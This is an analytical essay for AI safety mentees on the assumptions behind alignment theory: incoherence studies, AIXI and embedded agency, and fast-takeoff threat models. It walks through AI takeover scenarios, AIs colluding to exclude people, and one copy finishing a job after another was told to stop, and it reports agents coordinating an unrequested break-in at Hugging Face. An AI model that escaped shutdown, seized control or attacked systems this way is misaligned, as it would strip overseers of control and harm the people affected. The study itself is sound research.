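| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 9.5 or 12.5, equally often | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 69% |
| The average of 32 answers like those in the second row | 1 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 7% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, and not only because hard questions take longer. Among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

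Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

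The table shows one reason to be cautious about this measure. The second model's error is a fifth of the first's, but it scores as far more incoherent because the measure is the share of error that is random. An AI that almost never failed would score close to 100% if its few failures were random. The measure also compares behaviour with the right answer rather than with the system's own aims. An AI that wanted to hide something and told a different lie each time would seem incoherent, although its aim never changed.

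Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, but they also worry that if developers train a system towards the wrong target, the error from that target would come to dominate as the system grows more capable and other errors shrink. Alignment theorists have mostly had this case in mind.

The two studies don't conflict, since a model can rank 500 sentences without a cycle and still make scattered mistakes in a long programming task. Mazeika and colleagues found that stated preferences become more consistent with scale, which gives some reason to expect even more consistency from later models, but not to expect that those preferences will govern what the models do. Hägele and colleagues give a reason to doubt that more intelligent models will automatically act consistently over long tasks, though developers have strong incentives to improve this. Averaging 32 answers removes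 most of the variance. An agent can't average actions that it cannot undo, but it may learn to notice and correct its errors.

### Other ways to model an agent

Critics have proposed several alternatives to the single maximizer. In shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations, much as a person may want sweets more in a kitchen than in a library. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* similarly argues that people and animals don't behave as if they had one fixed utility function. One respondent to the essay accepts that such systems may exist but expects the AI that finally kills or saves us to be a coherent maximizer. Both sides could be right if they are describing different stages of development.

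Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality drops the independence axiom. Suppose one restaurant is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and another is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Bob. Garrabrant would score each option by multiplying the two people's expected values and taking the square root. Each restaurant scores √10, or about 3.2. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected value of 5.5, so it scores 5.5. The pair therefore prefers the toss to either restaurant. No expected-utility maximizer could have this preference, because a gamble's expected utility never exceeds the utility of its best outcome. Yet many people would call the toss fair and not irrational.

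Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. He describes many AI services, each with a bounded task, time and budget, which together could do what people expect from a single superintelligence. Ngo's more recent proposal, coalitional agency, treats an agent as an alliance of smaller agents that have different goals but have found a way to cooperate.

None of these yet has a body of results comparable to that of the utility framing. But a mentee can use them to make predictions that modeling the AI as a single maximizer wouldn't suggest, for instance that its attitude to shutdown will depend on the situation it thinks it is in.

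### What the framing is still good for

A mentee can still use expected-utility maximization to test designs. Asking what a perfect maximizer of an AI's proposed goal would do is a quick way to find loopholes, and *Corrigibility* found real ones this way. The answer shows what the goal permits, but it doesn't predict what a network trained on the goal will do.

The framing also suits systems that actually compute expected values, such as a planner that scores possible moves with an explicit function. Shah himself expects an AI with an explicitly represented utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

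For other systems, the philosopher Adam Bales recommends working with several models at once. He adds, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that a formal model of how an AI decides sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop. A mentee whose mentor says "it will maximize expected utility" can ask what the utility function ranks (states, histories or the AI's own actions) and what behaviour would show that the claim is false. Unless the mentor can name such behaviour, which would give the mentee something to test, the claim is only a convenient notation.

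## Examining the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment

"The Off-Switch Game" treats its robot as a Cartesian agent without saying so. Such an agent is much like a person playing a video game, since nothing on the screen can injure the player or change how the player thinks. Many formal models of rational choice share this assumption. One of them, AIXI, is defined precisely enough that we can see exactly where the assumption enters.

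### AIXI term by term

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal standard for general intelligence. At each step the agent sends out an action *a*, and its environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula for choosing the action at step *k* when the last step is *m*. It is easier to read in two parts:

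*w* = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)), over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *w*

*q* is a program that might describe the environment, and *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given the agent's actions, *q* must output everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the future under consideration. *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. In the second line, each Σ sums over what the agent might observe next, and each max is taken over what it might do in response. The arg max picks the first action of the best plan.

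Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the one remaining step, the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, while the longer one gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. The real formula does this with every possible program.

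Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But the formula places the agent outside its world in three ways:

- The agent is larger than its world. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, which no computer can do. Each candidate world is computable and AIXI is not, so none of the candidates contains AIXI.
- The agent isn't made of its world. Actions enter *q* as inputs, so a candidate world determines how the environment responds to an action but not why the agent took it.
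- The world can't alter the agent. Each later max takes for granted that the agent will still choose the best action by the same method, whatever has happened in between.

### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. AIXI could learn to predict what a sensor pointed at its memory chips would show after the blow, but *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that it would still be confident that its memories were safe.

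AIXI would have trouble learning about such dangers from experience. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), it learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Hutter suggested that a human could watch AIXI and control its rewards. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a version of this in which the human lowers the rewards as soon as AIXI starts to lift the anvil. That might work for anvils, and AIXI might generalize to other threats to its hardware. But it would still be learning which actions people punish, without any way to represent what the damage would do to its own reasoning.

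But Yudkowsky's prediction is stronger than the formula supports. A candidate program can stop producing output, for instance once the anvil falls. A program that stops before step *m* adds nothing to the sum, so AIXI treats that future as worth zero. If AIXI came to favour such a program, and other futures offered high reward, it would leave the anvil alone. The formula cannot express damage that leaves the agent running but changes how it chooses. If a blow would make AIXI pick the worst action from then on, it would still plan as if it will pick the best.

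### Alexei and Emmy

In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group behind *Corrigibility*, extended AIXI. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who worked there, later used AIXI as "a bit of a foil" in *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared online in 2018. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her environment and made of the same parts. She has no clean inputs and outputs, and she can think about and modify herself.

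Others had studied agents like Emmy before. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes extensive work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2011 and 2012. Demski and Garrabrant's contribution was to connect many puzzles their institute already worked on to one assumption. They sort the puzzles into four overlapping areas:

- **Decision theory** asks how Emmy can compare her options when she will take only one of them and may be able to work out which. The five-and-ten problem below is the main example.
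- **Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside the world they describe. Suppose someone is mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. No map can then be accurate.
- **Robust delegation** concerns handing a goal to a more capable successor or helper. If programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want. Hutter's remedy for the anvil therefore creates a problem of its own.
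- **Subsystem alignment** concerns conflict among an agent's own parts. An agent that builds houses might start a subprocess that cares only about stairs, which could then pursue stairs at the expense of houses.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

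This looks safe, but the agent takes the 5 if it searches for long enough. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
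4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much by reading its own code.
5. Löb's theorem says that if you can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", you can prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, but "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent never takes the 10, so it is useless as advice. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The agent can't avoid the problem by reasoning more, because more reasoning is what leads it to the proof.

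One proposed fix is for the agent to look for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds. That works here, but in a world with more complicated code the spurious proof may be the shorter one. An agent that uses probabilities has a different problem. To evaluate an action it is certain not to take, it has to divide by that action's probability, which is zero.

If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, no action has probability zero, but the agent can still reason badly about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be broken, so it keeps turning left. Forcing the agent to try actions at random gives it real data, but only about random actions, and the same actions can have different results when they are predictable.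 For example, someone applying to be a security guard might profit from one unpredictable theft but would still be foolish to become a person who steals.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why people find the problem easy. Whoever sets the problem can imagine putting a different agent into it, so they have already divided the universe into an agent and an environment with a place for one. Demski and Garrabrant consider this division most of the work of solving the problem. They had found the Cartesian assumption in their own habit of posing decision problems, as well as in Hutter's formula.

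### Three attempts at repair

*Reflective oracles* deal with agents that have to predict one another. If each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary computer can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability above one half.

A program can ask the oracle this question about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

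With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to the class of worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because an ordinary computer with random bits can approximate it ever more closely. Although the agent is no longer a different kind of thing from its world, it still has unlimited computing power, which they identify as a serious limitation.

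Garrabrant's later *Cartesian frames* let a theorist choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. A frame is a table whose rows are things the agent could do, whose columns are ways the rest of the world could be, and whose cells are the worlds that result. For an agent controlling a heater, the rows might be "on" and "off" and the columns "cold" and "mild". If the agent can see the weather, the table also has a row for "on only if it's cold". The same worlds fit into many such tables, so a theorist can compare different boundaries, but every table still separates an agent from the rest of the world.

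Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) departs further from AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations that run in it from nobody's point of view, and the agent has to locate itself among those computations. Because no agent can model everything, Kosoy uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. An odd consequence is that the agent can never consider it bad for a computation to run, even one that simulates suffering.

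### Testing the failures, 2025 and 2026

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions and its observations as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, which is why they built the reflective version. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody seems to have analysed the direct approach in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the joint version of AIXI on an environment that just repeats each action back to the agent. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given, so the short program "copy the last action" is always right and soon dominates. The joint version also scores its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a hypothesis that predicts actions well but observations badly can survive. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the joint version never becomes reliably confident in the copying rule.

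The proof of this failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The agent might never pick such a sequence itself, so the failure remains unproven when the agent chooses its own actions. The paper also shows that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 avoids the failure, because the agent then learns every deterministic environment.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns a rule governing part of a sequence even when it can't predict the rest. Suppose every second symbol repeats the one before it, while the others follow no computable pattern. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that applies the rule to the repeated symbols and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others. With a reflective oracle, the predictor can include this hypothesis among those it considers, and a Bayesian predictor's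 total log loss can exceed that of any hypothesis it considers by only a limited amount. Since the two make the same forecasts for the other symbols, all the excess loss comes from the repeated ones. If the hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor will give the correct repeated symbol a probability below one half fewer than 20 times, however long the sequence runs.

The result also holds for rules that determine only probabilities, a case that remains open for the ordinary predictor. It is only about prediction, so it doesn't establish how an agent should act.

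*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does deal with action. Its agents, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions as well as what they will see, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two copies of one AI playing a prisoner's dilemma might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. An embedded agent that assigns a 90% probability to its copy making the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. It cooperates whenever that probability is above 5/7, or about 71%.

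Philosophers have argued about this reasoning for decades. Critics say a choice should count only for what it causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues answer that ignoring the resemblance means ignoring a fact about the world. They prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge on the truth and it ends up doing nearly the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely others resemble it. The agents respond to their true resemblance only under further conditions.

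*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. It credits Meulemans and colleagues with addressing two defects: AIXI can't consider itself part of its environment, and it can't consider other AIXI agents there. That credit is fair, but the new ideal agent starts from a prior over all computable universes, so it is no closer to fitting inside one. Demski and Garrabrant treat it as central that Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, is smaller than her environment, and this problem remains the least addressed.

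### What the critics kept

The five-and-ten agent still maximizes its payoff, and the agents in the 2025 framework still maximize expected reward. Most of the repairs also keep the assumption that an agent is a distinct thing in the world. Demski and Garrabrant complain that game theory divides the world into agents and everything else, which they consider almost as bad as dualism. They also admit that whether one of two identical robots controls both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

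Orseau and Ring went furthest towards dropping the boundary, with a model in which the agent is only some of the bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model still keeps part of the boundary, because a designer outside the universe selects the agent. Removing the boundary completely may leave too little to prove anything about.

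*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes that we can best understand an AI system's usefulness by looking at the human, the tool and the environment together. It still describes the AI as an embedded agent, but one with an explicit budget for observing, acting, computing and remembering.

When one model runs as many copies, it matters what counts as the agent. Suppose an operator tells one copy to stop, and it stops, but another copy finishes the job. The agent obeyed if "agent" means a single running copy, but not if it means the model or the whole group of copies. A mentee who has inherited "agent" as an unexamined term may record this as a success without noticing that the verdict depends on which meaning is used. The term isn't a mistake, but a claim about what "the agent" will do should specify what it refers to.

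### The case for the Cartesian picture

Defenders of the assumption have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that unrealistic models can still be informative. Physicists learned a great deal from frictionless planes, although no real plane is frictionless. Wyeth and Hutter found it so hard to prove anything about joint AIXI that they think Hutter's original choice to study Cartesian agents was justified. Demski and Garrabrant agree that unrealistic models can be useful. They compare themselves to a theorist whose programmer colleague complains that nobody could ever run the model. The theorist answers that the aim is to understand something that will also matter for programs people do run.

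"Embedded Agency" argues that a bounded agent can approximate AIXI's way of updating its beliefs, but an embedded agent also has problems that AIXI doesn't have in any form, such as whether to trust a modified version of itself. Whether it is harmless to treat an agent as separate from its environment therefore depends on the system. A chess program whose moves can't affect the computer it runs on is close to Alexei, the paper's example of an agent outside its environment, while a coding agent that can edit its own instructions or start copies of itself is closer to Emmy, the paper's embedded agent.

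Sceptics can also ask whether anyone needs the theory. Evolution produced human brains without it, and people take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't predict that a future AI will take the $5, and they decline to link each puzzle to a particular accident. They worry that developers will build powerful systems with concepts that fail in the realistic case, and they judge that ordinary work on capabilities is unlikely to fix those concepts along the way. The theorems since 2018 solve some of the puzzles for idealized agents, but they don't show that builders of real systems need those solutions.

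### Why this lineage could criticise itself

Hutter wrote his assumption into a formula, so a critic could point to the place where actions enter *q*, and nobody could deny that AIXI relied on it. Demski and Garrabrant say that when they look at AIXI, they feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they wanted to understand Emmy in the same way. It is much harder to pinpoint an assumption in an agenda that exists only as essays and a mentor's advice.

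The criticism also met the lineage's own standards. The five-and-ten problem is a short program with a proof, so even a theorist who distrusts loose talk about selfhood can check it. People with a stake in the original model also took part, including Hutter, who co-wrote both the 2025 paper on AIXI's failures and the 2025 framework meant to repair them.

Demski and Garrabrant credit curiosity. They argue that researchers who treat each problem as a step towards safe AI are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a solid result, whereas asking what is confusing encourages them to recheck their assumptions. This is plausible, but they are explaining their own work. Curiosity led them to a better understanding of why the institute's existing problems were hard, but their new list of problems was, by their own account, largely a reorganisation of the previous one.

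Kusum wrote the 2026 paper as a fellowship project, with Cole Wyeth as one of two mentors. A year after Wyeth published the copying example as a failure, Kusum proved that a different predictor succeeds on it. This is a good way for a mentor to pass on self-criticism, but Wyeth had already found the weak point. A mentee looking for a weak point that the mentor has missed could start by examining the word "agent".

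## Examining the assumption of a fast takeoff by a single AI

The threat model in which one AI pulls ahead too quickly for anyone to stop it combines a claim about how fast AI will progress with a claim about how many AI systems will matter. A mentee who learns the two claims together can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### The five steps

The threat model has five steps:

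1. **Rapid self-improvement:** AI systems take over AI research, and progress becomes much faster.
2. **A decisive lead:** one project gets so far ahead that its rivals can't stop it, even together.
3. **One unified agent:** the leading project's AI pursues a single set of goals, however many copies of it are running.
4. **Misaligned goals:** those goals conflict with what people want.
5. **Takeover:** the AI is able to seize control, and does.

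Any of these could fail while the others hold. For example, research might speed up at five companies at once, leaving none with a decisive lead.

Suppose a mentee gives the steps probabilities of 60%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of about 6%. If new evidence about AI research raises the first number to 90%, the total rises only to about 9%. But 6% is not the mentee's probability of catastrophe, because a different disaster may still happen if a step fails.

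### From the 2008 debate to the 2025 book

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would also get better at making improvements, so a single project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which people sell, copy and share, so no single team was likely to outgrow the world economy.

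In "Economics of the Singularity", published the same year, Hanson looked at how much growth had sped up with farming and again with industry, and suggested that another jump of that kind could have the world economy doubling every week to month. But he expected the whole economy to speed up, so he accepted something like the first step while rejecting the second.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that a fast takeoff makes a single dominant AI more likely. If the leading project's rise takes days and its nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. This argument weakens as the rise gets slower, and the book also has a chapter on outcomes with many powerful AIs.

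The strongest current statement of the danger is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and don't design their goals, so a superintelligent system would pursue goals its makers never intended. They also argue that it would have no reason to keep people alive and could defeat them. Most of the argument concerns these last two claims. In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable spreads and gathers resources before it makes itself much smarter, so even there the danger doesn't begin with runaway self-improvement.

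Takeoff speed still affects how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If capabilities rise gradually, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and tests on it will be more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons would carry over even then, and much of their disagreement with more optimistic researchers is about this point.

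### A toy model of growth

Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improving an AI, divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Both can change as the AI gets better. A simple equation captures the result:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*k*

*I* is the AI's level of capability, *t* is time, and *k* says how strongly the current level speeds up further progress. If effort grows as *I*^*a* and difficulty as *I*^*b*, then *k* = *a* − *b*. Starting from *I* = 1, the levels are:

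| *k* | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.103 | 2.25 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.105 | 2.72 | 6.69 |
| 1.5 | 1.108 | 4.00 | 400 |

With *k* = 0.5, growth continues, but the percentage growth rate falls. With *k* = 1, growth is exponential. With *k* = 1.5, the first quadrupling takes 1 unit of time, the next takes 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. These times add up to 2, so the level goes to infinity at *t* = 2.

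Early data are weak evidence because the three levels in the first column, at *t* = 0.1, differ by only about half a percent, far less than the error in any measurement of AI capability.

Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines which side of that threshold real AI research would fall on if AI did all of it. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in the AI researchers makes the next one come sooner, which corresponds to *k* above 1. The report finds that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A companion report by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of about 1.2.

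That range includes both fizzling out and exploding. With one reasonable choice of the other parameters, the median of *r* = 1.2 gives *k* = 1.1, and the toy model then reaches only 2.87 at *t* = 1 and doesn't diverge until *t* = 10. Davidson and Houlden thought an explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one, but probably not more than ten.

The equation also assumes that improvements feed back instantly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the level can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least three months, the terms in the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years stop shrinking at 0.25, and the sum has no limit. This rules out reaching infinity at a finite date, but growth could still be faster than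 exponential, and takeoff could still be too fast for people to respond to.

### From speed to a decisive lead

The toy model also shows when speed would help a leader. Suppose a rival follows the same path 0.25 units of time behind. With *k* = 1, the leader is always 1.28 times as capable as the rival. With *k* = 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.27 when the rival starts to 1.14 at *t* = 1.9. With *k* = 1.5, it rises from 1.31 to more than 12 over the same period, even though the rival is still only 0.25 units behind.

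GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) likewise warns that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. The warning depends on the rival doing its own research. If the rival steals the leader's model or copies the leader's published methods, the lag shrinks. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, worries that China could steal a superintelligence partway through an explosion (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

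The source of the acceleration matters too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates improvements in software from improvements in chip design and in chip production. A company can improve its software without outside help, which favours a single leader. Building more chip factories takes suppliers in many countries, and each of them would have some power over the result.

A twelvefold lead on an index also doesn't show an ability to defeat everyone else. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* says that superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. That may be true of a system far beyond human experts, but the claim needs an argument about weapons, factories and how long they take to build, which a measurement of research speed doesn't provide.

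The third step, one unified agent, gets the least attention. In the AI 2027 scenario, which many newcomers have read, 400,000 copies of an AI work together as "a near-perfect hive mind" (Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*). Copies with the same training might well share goals, but they might also follow different instructions or report on one another.

An incident in July 2026 offers a little evidence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. So agents can coordinate an attack nobody asked for without acting as one mind. We can't tell from these numbers whether the other 500 or so declined or never had the chance.

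### Rival threat models

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argued that a slightly worse AI will come before any revolutionary one and will already have changed the world a good deal. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate. He and Yudkowsky later made a bet related to their disagreement about takeoff speed.

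His "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways of losing control without one dominant AI. In one, AI systems get very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or quarterly profit, and society slowly loses the ability to pursue anything else. In the other, training produces many systems that seek influence. They behave well until a war or another shock causes many of them to fail together.

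Andrew Critch's essay on multipolar failures (2021) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to disobey. Companies automate their management because automated firms outcompete the others. Those firms then trade mostly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Replacing any one AI or manager would not prevent this, because competition would push the replacement to behave the same way.

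*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this to culture and government. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that gets its revenue from AI labour needs them less. Critics ask why people with loyal AI advisers wouldn't see this coming and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that whoever acts first may lose out to competitors, and that people would have to object through institutions that have less and less reason to listen to them.

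"Distributional AGI Safety" (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of narrower agents that buy skills from one another. In that case, no single developer would have a dangerous system to test.

Each model directs a mentee towards different work:

| Threat model | How people lose control | Questions it makes central |
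|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff by one AI | One system overpowers everyone | Can we verify an AI's goals before it is able to take over? Will it accept correction? |
| "What failure looks like" | AIs pursue what we measure, and some seek influence | How can people supervise work they can't judge? What would make many systems fail at once? |
| Critch's multipolar failure | Automated firms outcompete those that people run | Which rules would stop competition from removing people? |
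| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Economies and states stop needing people | How can we measure human influence, and what preserves it? |
| "Distributional AGI Safety" | A network gains abilities that no member has | How should anyone audit agent markets, and who is liable? |

The shutdown problem is very different in the third row, because every AI in Critch's scenario could have a perfect off switch and every company might still be unable to afford to use it.

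Defenders of the single-AI model can reasonably respond that a world with many AIs might not stay that way. Systems that understand each other well could agree to share power among themselves and exclude people. In AI 2027, American and Chinese AIs do this by jointly designing a successor. People would then face something close to a singleton that arose from bargaining rather than a head start, so preventing it would require studying how AIs make agreements.

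### Whether newcomers hold this model by default

Surveys don't show that alignment researchers as a whole assume a fast takeoff by one AI. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. The 75 who replied disagreed widely, and no scenario dominated. They also gave substantial probability to scenarios that the survey didn't describe.

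One of the survey options was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. It combined assumptions about speed, the number of AIs, their goals and takeover, so someone who expected a fast takeover by many AIs had no obvious option to choose. The answers show that few researchers relied on the whole scenario, but not which part the others doubted.

Later surveys tend to ask about only one part of the assumption. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, according to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* That figure includes people who chose "about even" (41% to 60%). The question was about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, with no mention of whether one AI or thousands would be responsible. The traditional view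 that McLean heard from many experts, that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, also doesn't specify the number of AIs.

Introductory courses have taught alternatives to a fast takeoff by a single AI for years. AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used curriculum that Richard Ngo designed, assigned "What failure looks like" as a core reading on threat models. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) treats malicious use, races between developers and accidents inside organisations as equal in importance to rogue AI. A mentee who has taken such a course has at least encountered these alternatives.

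Newcomers may have read about alternatives to the single-AI model without using them in their own thinking, and neither the surveys nor the reading lists record what newcomers believe. A programme could easily find out by asking mentees, before they first meet their mentor, to write a page on how AI might cause a catastrophe. If most pages describe one AI and hardly any explain why there is only one, mentees are assuming a single AI by default. Until somebody does this, the claim that newcomers hold the model by default is a guess, though it may be true of particular lineages.

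### The evidence on speed in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the first step was no longer purely theoretical. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. As in the toy model, there are three regimes, depending on whether the total strength of the feedback is below, at or above 1.

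They estimate that strength by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1. The second is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The third, roughly 6.5, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). For the product to exceed 1, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

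Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, which the average doesn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the gain would be ln 4 / 9, or 15% per point, right at the threshold.

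They also describe ways an acceleration could stall. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even making that one free would only double overall efficiency. Progress might also be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine authors say the evidence for such obstacles isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

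The September paper from GovAI, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, makes a bolder estimate. It projects that if nothing stalls the process, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, which would fit a year of today's research into about five weeks (Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026)). It also says that the explosion has not begun, and describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, as Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* reports. One obstacle it lists, that training a large model takes three months or more, is an example of Ord's generation time. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month training run would have to deliver as much as two and a half years of progress at today's pace, unless developers found quicker ways to update a model.

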